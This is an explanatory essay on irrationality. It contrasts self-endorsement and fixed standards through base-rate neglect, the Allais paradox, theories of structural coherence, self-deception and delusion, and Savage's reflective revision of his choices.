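# Is irrationality failure by one's own standards or by a fixed standard?

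## What it means to call a belief or a choice irrational

Irrationality is a defect in how someone forms beliefs or makes choices. Philosophers, economists and psychologists apply the word to things as different as a superstition, a botched probability estimate and a purchase the buyer cannot explain, but they disagree about what makes any of these irrational. On one view, a person is irrational only if she fails by her own standards, meaning that her belief or choice clashes with something else she accepts, or would accept once somebody pointed out the clash. On the rival view, some rules of sound belief and choice apply to everyone, and breaking one is irrational even for a person who has heard the rule explained and rejects it.

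Which view one takes usually makes no difference, because most people who make a mistake in reasoning will admit it when they see it. It matters when someone looks at the alleged mistake and does not think it is one. Arguments about belief and arguments about choice each have a standard example of such a person.

### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test catches every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. A woman tests positive, and her doctor knows nothing else about her. How likely is she to have the disease?

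Take 100,000 people. Of these, 100 have the disease, and all 100 test positive. The other 99,900 are healthy, and 5% of them, or 4,995, test positive as well. That makes 5,095 positive results, of which 100 belong to people who are ill, and 100 divided by 5,095 is 1.96%, or about 2%. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising the chance of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, gives the same figure directly:

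P(ill | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0196

Statisticians call this 1 in 1,000 the *base rate*, the share of people who have the disease before anyone tests them. Healthy people outnumber the ill so heavily that even a small error rate among the healthy produces about fifty false alarms for every real case.

Doctors often get this wrong. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describe a 1978 study in which Casscells and colleagues put a version of the question to medically trained physicians. Of these, 18% answered 2% and 45% answered 95%. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with 61 respondents in *Medicine’s Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, and 14 gave the right answer while 27 said 95%, according to a passage that Greenspun (2015) quotes in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with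 math*. The 95% presumably comes from subtracting the false-alarm rate from 100%, which instead gives the chance that a healthy person tests negative. The question in those studies did not mention how many true cases the test catches, so respondents had to assume a figure. This doesn't justify answering 95%, since a test that missed some cases would make the answer lower than 2%.

Two people, Nora and Victor, might both answer 95%. Nora looks at the count above, realises that she forgot about the healthy people, and changes her answer to 2%. Victor also follows the arithmetic and agrees that only 100 of the 5,095 are ill, but he replies that these are facts about a crowd. He says that the test is wrong 5% of the time, so his own chance of being ill is 95%, and that the base rate has nothing to do with him.

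Nora made a mistake by her own standards. Victor is harder to classify. If he applies his rule to each of the 5,095 people with a positive result, he should expect about 4,840 of them to be ill, but he has already agreed that the number is 100. His rule also gives a 95% chance of illness for a disease that nobody has. If either consequence bothers him, he is in the same position as Nora, though he took longer to reach it. If neither does, anyone who wants to call him irrational needs a standard that he does not share.

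There is some reason to think that people like Nora are common. Johnson and Tubau also describe an experiment by Cosmides and Tooby, who restated the problem in counts of people and asked how many of those who test positive would actually have the disease. 72% answered correctly. The comparison with the physicians is imperfect, because different people took part and the new wording stated that the test catches every case. Still, the result suggests that many people who say 95% are able to see why that answer is wrong.

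### Preferences, utilities and axioms

The example about choice needs some vocabulary from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A *preference* is a comparison: an agent prefers one option to another, or is indifferent between them. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

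EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

According to *expected utility theory*, a rational agent ranks options by this number. The theory allows for caution. Someone who would rather have $100 than toss a coin for $50 or $150 fits the theory if each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before.

Few people could state their own utilities precisely. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern avoided this problem by starting from preferences. They proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy four general conditions, or *axioms*, then the agent's ranking of gambles matches their expected utility under some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. One axiom requires that the agent can compare any two gambles, and another requires that preferences vary continuously with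 the probabilities. The other two matter more for disputes about irrationality.

*Transitivity* requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Independence* requires that a part shared by two gambles not affect which one the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states this more exactly: an agent must like one lottery at least as much as another if and only if the agent ranks them the same way after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Leonard Savage's version, the *sure-thing principle*, concerns acts whose results depend on events. If two acts have the same result unless some event happens, a preference between them should depend only on their results if it does happen.

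An agent is *coherent* when her beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together, whether or not they are true or good. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Buchak compares the axioms of decision theory with logic. A logician can tell that two beliefs contradict each other without knowing which is true, and a decision theorist can tell that some preferences break transitivity without asking whether the things preferred are worth having. Buchak treats whether beliefs fit the evidence, or desires fit what is good, as a separate question of reasonableness.

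She also separates three uses of this machinery. In the *normative* use, theorists ask how people ought to choose. In the *descriptive* use, researchers, mostly psychologists and economists, try to predict what people will choose. They have largely given up on expected utility theory for that purpose because people depart from it in regular ways. In the *interpretive* use, theorists infer what someone believes and wants from what that person does. If a woman who generally carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50% or more leaves it at home one day, although she thinks rain is almost certain, the natural reading is that she still has the desires that most of her choices point to and made a mistake, not that she has started to enjoy getting wet.

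An interpreter can judge that an agent has failed by the standard of the agent's own desires. Buchak adapts a case of Savage's about a man buying a new car. He will add $200 to the price to get one with a radio, yet if the car had no radio, he would refuse to spend $200 on putting one in. Suppose his other choices indicate that he values $200 more than a radio. Then paying extra for the radio goes against his own desires, and an interpreter can say so without any opinion on what radios are worth. The axioms alone do not determine which preference he should change. He could stop paying for the radio, or keep that preference and revise the others to match.

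### The Allais problem

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that still divides decision theorists. He used millions of francs, but the usual modern version is in dollars. The first choice is between these:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

And the second is between these:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
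- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. In the first choice, A guarantees a fortune, so taking even a 1% risk of leaving with nothing looks foolish. In the second, they will probably win nothing either way, and the odds differ by only one percentage point, so it seems reasonable to try for the bigger prize.

No utility function fits this pair of choices under expected utility theory. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means that

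u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Ordinary caution about money does not remove the contradiction, because caution only changes those utilities.

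A lottery with 100 tickets makes the source of the trouble visible.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so by the sure-thing principle, anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that the algebra alone counts only against expected utility theory as a whole. Blaming von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom also requires assuming that people treat a lottery whose prize is another lottery as equivalent to the single lottery with the same final odds.

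In the experiments from 1968 to 1979 that Mongin reviews, the share of subjects who violated the theory ranged from 27% to 61%. Because of those experiments, the problem is now known as evidence about real behaviour, but Mongin argues that Allais did not intend it that way. Allais was writing about "the rational man", and he thought that a very prudent and perfectly sensible person could choose A and D. On that reading, the problem is an objection to the axiom, and a person can violate the axiom without being irrational.

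His defenders have since found ways to justify the choices. One is to describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing under B comes with regret at having passed up a sure million, so it is a different outcome from getting nothing under D. The two inequalities then no longer share the same u(0), and the contradiction disappears. Another is to give up plain averaging. Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive gain in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the utilities are 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and the agent squares the probabilities. A is then worth 1, and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The agent takes A and D. Fitting the choices into a formula does not prove them rational,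 but it does make them harder to dismiss as confused.

### Faults of other kinds

A belief can be false, or a choice can turn out badly, without being irrational. Nora, who settled on 2%, may turn out to be one of the unlucky hundred, but her belief that she was probably healthy was still the right one to hold given what she knew. Victor may turn out to be ill, but that would not make his reasoning any better. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has had bad luck, which is no evidence that she chose badly.

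What counts for belief is how it stands to the evidence. The philosopher Bortolotti, writing about delusions, calls people epistemically irrational when they lack evidence for a belief before adopting it, or when they do not respond to evidence against it afterwards. Truth does not come into this definition, and neither does harm. She discusses a musician, BX, who became quadriplegic in an accident and went on believing that his relationship was intact after his partner had left him and refused to communicate with him. The belief gave him hope at a terrible time, and it was irrational all the same. (Nor does the definition require that BX himself accept a duty to follow the evidence, so it sits more comfortably with the rival view than with the idea that people fail only by standards of their own.)

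Ignorance is also different from irrationality. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes Alex, a baseball player who fails a drug test that is 95% accurate. Nobody can work out how likely he is to be guilty from that alone. A doctor may also reason correctly from a wrong figure. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, while the evidence put it at 0.2%. Someone who believed that 10% of people had the disease in Nora's example and applied Bayes' theorem correctly would answer 69%. Her answer would be badly wrong, but the error would come from what she had learned about the disease.

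David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On his view, as Buchak explains it, people can be criticised as irrational for choosing means that are insufficient for their ends, but not for the ends themselves. A cruel man who has orderly preferences and pursues them efficiently would not count as irrational. Philosophers who think that desires can be unreasonable in themselves may want to call him irrational, but they would need an argument beyond the fact that he is cruel.

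### Two standards and four combinations

According to the *self-endorsement standard*, an agent is irrational only if its attitudes or choices fail by standards it accepts, or would accept after reflection. According to the *fixed standard*, some rules of belief or choice bind every agent, whether or not the agent accepts them.

Without the words "would accept after reflection", a person who had never thought about base rates could hardly violate her own standards by ignoring them, and Nora might not count as irrational. But the more reflection the standard assumes, the fewer people like Victor there will be. If the test is what Victor would accept after unlimited time, perfect information and flawless reasoning, he will presumably arrive at 2% like everyone else, and the self-endorsement standard becomes the same as the fixed one. The reflection therefore has to be of a kind that the actual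 person could go through, as in the economist Itzhak Gilboa's proposal that rationality depends on what people stand by once someone has explained the analysis to them.

The fixed standard also leaves open which rules are binding. Hardly anyone agrees with Victor about base rates, but Allais's defenders dispute that rational choices must satisfy the independence axiom.

Since an agent can pass or fail by either standard, there are four combinations.

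| | Passes the fixed standard | Fails the fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes by own standards** | Someone who answers 2% and accepts the calculation | Victor, who answers 95% and stands by it |
| **Fails by own standards** | Otto, who breaks his own rule and takes B and D | Nora, before she corrects herself |

Otto has a settled rule never to gamble with a sure million, and he would still endorse it after any amount of thought. Offered the Allais choices, he breaks the rule by taking B on an impulse, and then takes D. That pair is consistent with expected utility theory, so his preferences satisfy the axioms even though he fails by his own standard. But if the fixed standard requires everyone to follow the principles they accept, he fails by both standards and belongs with Nora. His square would then be empty, and any argument that used him to show that the fixed standard misses something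 would fail.

The real disagreement is about Victor's square. A person who has read the algebra and still prefers A and D belongs in it if everyone must satisfy independence. If they need not, and her beliefs and choices have no other faults, she belongs with the person who answers 2%.

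## Irrationality as conflict within one person's beliefs, judgements and reasoning

Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate, but also that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal will think the first belief is mistaken, an anarcho-capitalist will think the second is, and someone with no political views may have no opinion. All three can still agree that Ravi is irrational to hold both. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) and shows much of the appeal of the self-endorsement standard. Onlookers can criticize Ravi without settling anything about taxation, because the conflict is between two of his own beliefs.

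Philosophers call incoherence among a person's attitudes (such as beliefs, intentions, preferences and fears) *structural irrationality*. They contrast it with *substantive irrationality*, a failure to respond to the reasons one has, such as believing in astrology against all the evidence. Some, including John Broome, think only the structural failure should be called "irrational". This view is fairly common among philosophers who study action but much rarer among those who study belief, most of whom think a person who ignores evidence is irrational even if her beliefs are coherent.

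### Four definitions of the conflict

In the best-known definition, which T. M. Scanlon gave in 1998, people are irrational in the clearest sense when their attitudes do not match what they themselves judge. Someone is irrational in this sense if they keep believing something they judge they have good reason to reject, or if they don't form the intention to do something they judge they have an overwhelmingly good reason to do. *Predictably Irrational?*, a philosophical chapter that defends Scanlon, adds the case of someone who fears the spider in the bath while knowing that there is nothing to fear.

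Scanlon called this sense of irrationality narrow. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They have been careless, but Scanlon would not call them irrational, because they don't think they have any reason to doubt the answer. By his definition, Nora was also wrong but not irrational when she said 95% before seeing the count. His definition is narrower than the self-endorsement standard, which also takes reflection into account.

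Derek Parfit thought that Scanlon had defined "irrational" too narrowly. In ordinary use, he said, the word expresses strong criticism, like "foolish" and "crazy", and applies to people who ignore clear and decisive reasons, whether or not they recognise them as reasons. *Predictably Irrational?* replies that Parfit's usage lumps together very different failings, such as a bad logician's fallacy and a fear that someone knows is groundless. That is a good argument for having two words, but it does much less to show that "irrational" has to be the word for the second failing.

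Richard Foley's test depends on what a person would say on reflection, rather than on what she judges now. Roughly, a belief is rational for someone if it would survive her own criticism after she had thought hard about it, using her own deepest standards for reaching the truth. Nora's answer fails this test, and Victor's passes if he would go on defending it. Foley's view is closer than Scanlon's to the self-endorsement standard, and it has the same difficulty of deciding how much reflection to allow.

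In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Donald Davidson located irrationality in a conflict within the mind, where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he held that explaining an action by a reason means naming its cause, since someone may have many reasons for what she did but have acted on only one. If reasons are mental causes, there may also be mental causes that are not reasons. In one of his examples, a young man wishes he had well-shaped calves, and the wish causes him to believe that he has them. The wish gives him a motive for the belief, but it is no evidence about his legs.

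Such causes are not odd when they operate between two people. If a woman grows a beautiful flower to tempt her neighbour into the garden, her wish causes him to come in, but his reason is the flower. Davidson concluded that when the same thing happens inside one person, the mind must have parts that can act on each other somewhat as two people do. In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen defends this view against two objections from the philosopher John Heil, who thought that the divided mind looked implausible once anyone spelled out the metaphor, and that other explanations of irrationality could do without it. Davidson's definition does not seem to depend on who is right, because a wish can produce a belief without supporting it whether or not the mind has parts.

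The decision researchers Weiss and Weiss, writing about everyday choices, complained that people call a choice irrational when they would not have made it themselves, although an onlooker seldom knows what the chooser wanted. They proposed calling a decision irrational if it is inconsistent with a policy the decision-maker had already established. This usually happens when something in the situation briefly makes an option more tempting than normal. Otto's impulsive decision to gamble with a sure million fits this definition.

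Weiss and Weiss allow, as they must, that people who break their policies are not necessarily foolish. Suppose a man vows never to speak to his brother again and then phones him at Christmas. On their account, the decision is irrational because it breaks his policy, though he may come to think it was very sensible. The problem is that a policy reflects a past judgement. If the man had already changed his mind about his brother when he phoned, Scanlon would not consider the call irrational.

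### Conflict at a moment and conflict in a process

Celia and Tom read in a magazine that people with their star sign will come into money in March, and both believe it. Tom regards horoscopes as good evidence. Celia thinks they are worthless, but nothing else has led her to expect money.

Tom's belief agrees with everything else he accepts, so anyone who calls it irrational has to rely on the evidence about astrology rather than a conflict among his attitudes. He may, however, have a conflict he has not noticed. If he laughs at tea-leaf readers because their predictions fail, but would admit that horoscopes fail just as often, Foley could fault him. If he has no such belief, he is one of the coherent eccentrics that defenders of the fixed standard rely on for much of their case.

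Whether Celia's attitudes clash depends on what she knows about herself. If she knows that her belief comes from the magazine and that she has no evidence for it, she believes something while also believing that her evidence does not support it. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, and the conflict is between attitudes she holds at the same time. If she has forgotten the magazine and assumes that she must have heard about the money from someone reliable, her present attitudes no longer clash, and Scanlon would have nothing to object to. The fault is then in how she formed the belief, since she took it from a source she does not trust. Davidson's definition still applies to her, and so does Foley's if reflection would lead her to remember the magazine.

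Niko Kolodny distinguished *state requirements* from *process requirements*. A state requirement concerns which attitudes a person has together, such as the requirement not to believe both that it will rain and that it will not. A process requirement concerns how she forms, keeps or drops attitudes. For example, she must not form a belief on grounds that she considers worthless. Kolodny argued that only process requirements can guide reasoning, and that a complete list of them would leave philosophers with no further use for state requirements. His critics reply that evidence is a reason to be in a state, that of believing something, and that people easily let evidence guide them.

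At the other extreme, *Are There Process-Requirements of Rationality?* argues that rationality imposes no process requirements, on the only workable definition of the term. Wishful thinking makes this hard to accept. Davidson's young man could wish for well-shaped calves and then come to believe he had them because a tailor measured them and told him so. He would have the same wish and belief as in the wishful case, acquired in the same order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what seems wrong in wishful thinking is specifically the process that produced the belief.

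The two kinds of requirement can lead to different conclusions about another case from *Predictably Irrational?*. Karen believes, because of some test results, that she has an aptitude for science and music but not for history and philosophy. She then learns that she was given the wrong results, but she goes on believing it. According to the chapter, she is open to criticism but not irrational, because she does not judge that she has a good reason to reject the belief. On a process requirement, she is irrational if she had nothing else to go on, because she keeps the belief after losing what she herself took to be its whole support. This seems closer to the truth about her, although she may have other grounds for the belief, such as good marks in physics, in which case she would not be irrational on either requirement.

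### Self-deception and delusion

In *Irrationality*, Sullivan-Bissett describes Katie, who believes that her wife is faithful despite strong evidence of an affair, and Glen, who believes that an impostor has replaced his daughter. Katie is a standard case of self-deception and Glen of delusion. Most people would probably call Glen the more irrational.

Noordhof (2024), in *Irrationality and the Failures of Consciousness*, argues for the opposite ranking. If Katie attended fully to her belief and how she came by it, including the evidence she avoided and the excuses she made, she would find the belief hard to keep. Noordhof takes this instability as a sign of how irrational self-deceived people are, because the belief survives only while they avoid looking at it properly. Other philosophers often take it as a sign that self-deceived people are still responsive to reason.

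Many delusions about a single subject, by contrast, start from a strange experience. Glen, for example, might look at his daughter and find that she strikes him as a stranger. He gives weight to what his experience presents as true and finds it hard to attend to anything that has less impact on him. Noordhof regards both tendencies as ordinary features of human minds. Attention does not undermine Glen's belief as it would Katie's, because the strange experience is what holds his attention.

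If irrationality is conflict within a person, it is easy to see why Noordhof ranks Katie as more irrational than Glen. She protects her belief from her own assessment of it, while Glen may not be protecting his from anything. On Bortolotti's definition, Glen is seriously irrational because he is unmoved by all the evidence that the woman is his daughter. Much of the dispute over who is more irrational therefore comes from the choice of standard.

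Both cases are less clear-cut than this suggests. If Glen believes that a stranger has taken his daughter's place but makes no attempt to find her, his belief is hard to reconcile with his love for her. Katie may have deceived herself so thoroughly that each excuse now looks sound to her. Her present beliefs would then agree with one another, and the conflict would lie in how she formed them, because she was led by a wish rather than by evidence. Noordhof also sets aside delusions that involve self-deception, and BX's comforting belief about his relationship may be one of these.

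### Why conflict should count as irrational

Contradictory beliefs, neglected intentions and circular preferences do not look much alike, so philosophers who treat them as a single kind of fault need to explain what they have in common.

In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes that attitudes are jointly incoherent if and only if anyone who has them all is disposed to give up at least one under conditions of full transparency, and this disposition is part of what makes them the attitudes they are. A person meets those conditions when she knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without self-deception and without one part of her mind being cut off from another, even if she does not think that they break a rule.

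Suppose a woman knows that her friend's partner is cheating. She intends to tell her friend herself and believes that the only way to do it is to phone today. She may still have no intention of phoning, perhaps because the call would be so awkward that she avoids thinking about the intention and the belief together. But if she said aloud that she definitely intends to tell her friend, that phoning today is the only way, and that she has no intention of phoning, listeners would think she was joking. Worsnip's explanation is that a person who could sincerely say this would not really intend to tell her friend, though she might wish to.

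He extends the idea to transitivity. A philosopher planning his Saturday prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article. The philosopher can hold these preferences as long as he thinks about only two options at a time, but he would find them hard to sustain if he considered all three preferences together.

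Ordinary weakness of will is hard for Worsnip to explain. A smoker can light a cigarette while clearly thinking that she ought not to. Most philosophers accept that this happens, and if it does, she can keep both her judgement and her lack of any intention to stop even when both are fully transparent to her. Worsnip answers that the disposition comes in degrees, so weakness of will is a milder incoherence than a flat contradiction. But Scanlon counted failing to do what one judges one has overwhelming reason to do among the clearest cases of irrationality, so an account of inner conflict that makes it marginal has a serious problem.

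Julian Fink argues that Worsnip's definition also counts some people as irrational when they are not. In *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (2023), he imagines someone who wants to go skiing but has no belief about whether she wants to. Once she became fully aware of the desire, she would believe that she had it. The combination therefore could not last under full transparency, yet there is nothing irrational about it. Fink had already objected in *What (in)coherence is not* (2022) that, on Worsnip's definition, having a single attitude is enough to make a person incoherent.

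Others doubt that the dispositions are universal. Some logicians think that the sentence "this sentence is false" is both true and false, and they are not inclined to revise their view when they notice the contradiction. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, go further and claim that believers can be "as bizarrely irrational as you like". They are arguing against the philosopher David Lewis, who held that anyone with beliefs must be at least minimally rational. They reply that everyday irrationality is continuous with more extreme forms that nobody has but that we can conceive of, and that we can even conceive of whole communities of believers who fall below any minimal standard. If they are right, someone could notice that two of their beliefs contradict each other and not be inclined to give up either, and Worsnip could not say that this inclination is part of what belief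 is.

Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, defends a different explanation, which Errol Lord has also developed. On their account, certain combinations of attitudes are irrational because at least one of the attitudes must lack sufficient support from the reasons that the person's evidence makes available to her. For example, nobody's evidence can sufficiently support both a belief and its opposite, so someone who knows only that Ravi holds two contradictory beliefs can infer that at least one of them lacks sufficient support, but not which one.

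This explanation fits the smoker's case well. If she has sufficient evidence that she ought to stop, she has decisive reason to intend to stop. If she lacks that evidence, she has decisive reason not to believe that she ought to stop. She believes that she ought to stop but does not intend to, so she goes against a decisive reason in either case.

The harder cases are those in which every attitude in the combination is permissible. In Fink's example, someone intends to heal from a deep trauma and also intends not to smoke, and her reasons permit both. She has good evidence that she cannot heal without smoking, and she believes it. None of the three attitudes goes against a decisive reason, but she would be irrational to hold them all. Degrees of belief raise the same problem. Perhaps the evidence permits a confidence of either 0.60 or 0.61 that it will rain, and so of either 0.40 or 0.39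 that it will not. A person who chose 0.61 and 0.40 would have two degrees of confidence that are each permissible but add up to more than 1.

Kolodny and Lord have suggested that adopting an intention changes a person's reasons, so that a woman who intends to heal acquires a reason to do whatever healing requires. The problem with this reply is that bad intentions would create reasons too. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a man who intends to kill someone in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. Few people would say that the intention gives him a reason to use one. Kiesewetter answers instead that people who keep intentions they will not carry out are liable to waste their resources. This claim is more modest, but it reduces the conflict to a kind of inefficiency, and keeping such an intention sometimes wastes almost nothing.

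Worsnip raises a similar objection using circular preferences. If the options are too different to rank, a person's reasons might permit each of these preferences. Kiesewetter doubts that such preferences are always irrational, and he thinks a good theory can justify giving up a weak intuition about an unusual case. He also asks why anybody should care about coherence as Worsnip describes it. In his 2021 book, *Fitting Things Together*, Worsnip holds that the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is itself a reason to treat it as off-limits in deliberation. Kiesewetter compares this to claiming that rules of grammar are themselves reasons to obey them. People do have reason to speak grammatically, but only because they want to be understood. Worsnip needs to explain why coherence is different, and Kiesewetter thinks he has not.

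Fink's own proposal borrows from both sides. In its simplest version, attitudes are irrational together when they cannot all succeed. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention only if the person carries it out, so neither contradictory beliefs nor contradictory intentions can both succeed. The proposal also covers the woman with the trauma, because if her belief is true, she will fail to carry out one of her two intentions. Fink adds that the impossibility must be transparent to the person, so a contradiction that only a long proof would reveal doesn't make anyone irrational. It is less clear what success would mean for a confidence of 0.61, which is neither true nor false.

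Kiesewetter and Lord's account belongs with the fixed standard, because it treats conflict as evidence that a person has failed to respond to her reasons, whether or not she recognises them as reasons. Worsnip's account seems more favourable to self-endorsement, since it refers only to the person's own attitudes, but he requires that *every* agent be disposed to give the combination up and explicitly excludes dispositions that are one person's quirk. On both accounts, Ravi cannot escape the charge of irrationality by announcing that contradictions don't bother him, because it is not up to him which of his attitudes conflict.

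### Whether a belief can recover from a bad start

In February Celia receives a letter from a solicitor. An aunt has left her some money, and it will arrive in March. She now has excellent evidence for the belief she took from the horoscope.

If she goes on believing it because of the letter, it is hard to see what is still wrong with the belief. She is rational to hold it now, although she was irrational to adopt it in January. But the letter might make no difference to her. She was already sure about the money, and she would stay just as sure if the letter turned out to be a hoax. She would then have good evidence but not hold the belief because of it. Her belief would still rest on the horoscope, so the original objection would still apply.

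Suppose instead that no letter comes and that she has forgotten the magazine. Some epistemologists, including Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, hold that no requirement of rational belief links one time with another. If so, only Celia's present situation matters, and the forgotten horoscope cannot count against her. Most people have also forgotten where they learned that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and if forgetting a belief's source made it irrational, nearly everything they know would be irrational. It seems fairer to criticise Celia for what she did in January than for trusting her memory now.

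Celia's belief may still have a present defect other than conflict. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, object that philosophers usually treat attitudes as coherent whenever they are not incoherent. By that measure, a random collection of unrelated attitudes is as coherent as a closely connected set. They instead define coherence by whether attitudes support one another. If Celia has a vague impression that she heard about the money from someone reliable, that may give her belief some support. If she has nothing at all, her other beliefs neither contradict her expectation nor support it.

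### Which attitude should go

Ava, an environmental activist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. She does not intend to do it. Her belief and her lack of intention conflict, and philosophers disagree about what follows. They have two ways of stating the requirement that she breaks:

- Narrow scope: if Ava believes that she ought to do something, then rationality requires her to intend to do it.
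- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if Ava believes that she ought to do something, she intends to do it.

The two readings differ in what the word "requires" governs. On the narrow reading, Ava's belief is enough to require her to intend the extinction of humanity. On the wide reading, she is required only to avoid having the belief without the intention, and she can do so by giving up the belief. This is a strong point in favour of the wide reading.

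Critics of the wide reading reply that it treats the two ways of resolving a conflict too equally. Suppose a man believes he ought to see a dentist but does not intend to go. He could resolve the conflict by booking an appointment or by persuading himself, because he does not want to go, that his teeth are fine. The second seems much worse. Defenders of the wide reading agree, but they treat it as a requirement on which states a person may combine, and they add a separate requirement on how a person may form beliefs. The second requirement rules out the man's belief that his teeth are fine, because not wanting to go is no evidence about his teeth.

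But reluctance is not always a bad guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he cannot do it and concludes that he is wicked. He could instead have taken his reluctance as a sign that something was wrong with the judgement, and reconsidered whether he owed Jim's owner anything. His case differs from that of the man and the dentist because his reluctance comes from knowing Jim as a friend, which does bear on how he ought to treat him.

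When two of a person's attitudes conflict, her other attitudes sometimes settle which of the two doesn't fit. Suppose Ava believes she ought to destroy humanity but doesn't intend to. She presumably loves some people and values many things that would disappear along with humanity, so the belief doesn't fit. But if she had already rearranged her other values to suit the belief, her lack of intention would be what didn't fit. She could then restore coherence more easily by forming the intention than by giving up the belief, and anyone who thought she should give up the belief would have to say what was wrong with it.

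## Rationality as what a person still accepts after the analysis is explained

Someone who discovers a conflict among her preferences still has to decide which to change. Leonard Savage faced this decision in 1952, when Allais presented him with the two choices at a symposium in Paris. Savage chose A and D, which violated the sure-thing principle and therefore his own axioms. *The Relationship Between Rationality and Reasoning in Rational Choice and Behavioural Economics* (Staras, 2019) goes step by step through the passage in Savage's 1954 book that explains how he changed his mind.

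Savage's prizes were $500,000 and $2.5 million, half those in the version given earlier, with the same odds. He laid out the choices as the same lottery with 100 tickets, set aside tickets 12 to 100 because they could not affect either choice, and looked at the other eleven.

| Options | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B and D | nothing | $2.5 million |

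Both choices now came down to whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He consulted his own taste and found he would rather have the gift, so he kept his preference for A over B and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he admitted he still felt drawn to his original choices.

The sure-thing principle ruled out choosing A with D, but it did not determine which preference Savage should give up. He could also have restored consistency by choosing B and D, and would have done so if he had preferred the ten chances in eleven. Staras argues that Savage did not even need to believe that he ought to obey the principle. He needed a simpler question that he could answer with more confidence.

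A defender of Allais can object that this question is no more neutral than the original ones. C was first described as an 11% chance of a prize. With 89 tickets removed, it looks like a sure thing, which is what first drew Savage to A. Savage thought the smaller table showed him his real choice, but Allais could say that it left out the tickets that made C a long shot. Savage's change of mind is good evidence of what he accepted on reflection, but much weaker evidence of what everyone should accept.

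### The definition

Gilboa and his fellow economist David Schmeidler made a person's response to this sort of argument the test of rationality. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, they call an action rational for someone if seeing an analysis of her decision, without any additional information, does not make her regret the action or feel embarrassed by it. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, restates the test as whether she wishes to change her behaviour. By this test, Savage's original pair of choices was irrational for him, because he came to think he had made a mistake.

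To apply the test, someone explains a choice, a series of choices or a way of choosing to the person responsible. The explanation may include an axiom, a proof, some arithmetic or a second description of the same options, as long as it uses only facts she already had. The count of 100,000 people qualifies because it uses only the figures in the question. Nora's response to it shows that answering 95% was irrational for her. Telling a doctor that a disease is rarer than he thought does not qualify, and neither does telling a gambler that his bet has lost, however much he regrets placing it, because these are new facts.

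The explainer then checks whether the person wishes they had chosen differently. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe this wish as a preference about preferences, and it may coexist with the old temptation, as it did for Savage. A choice is not irrational merely because a better one was possible. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, point out that chess players are rarely embarrassed at not playing perfectly, because they cannot work out the perfect moves and criticism will not change that.

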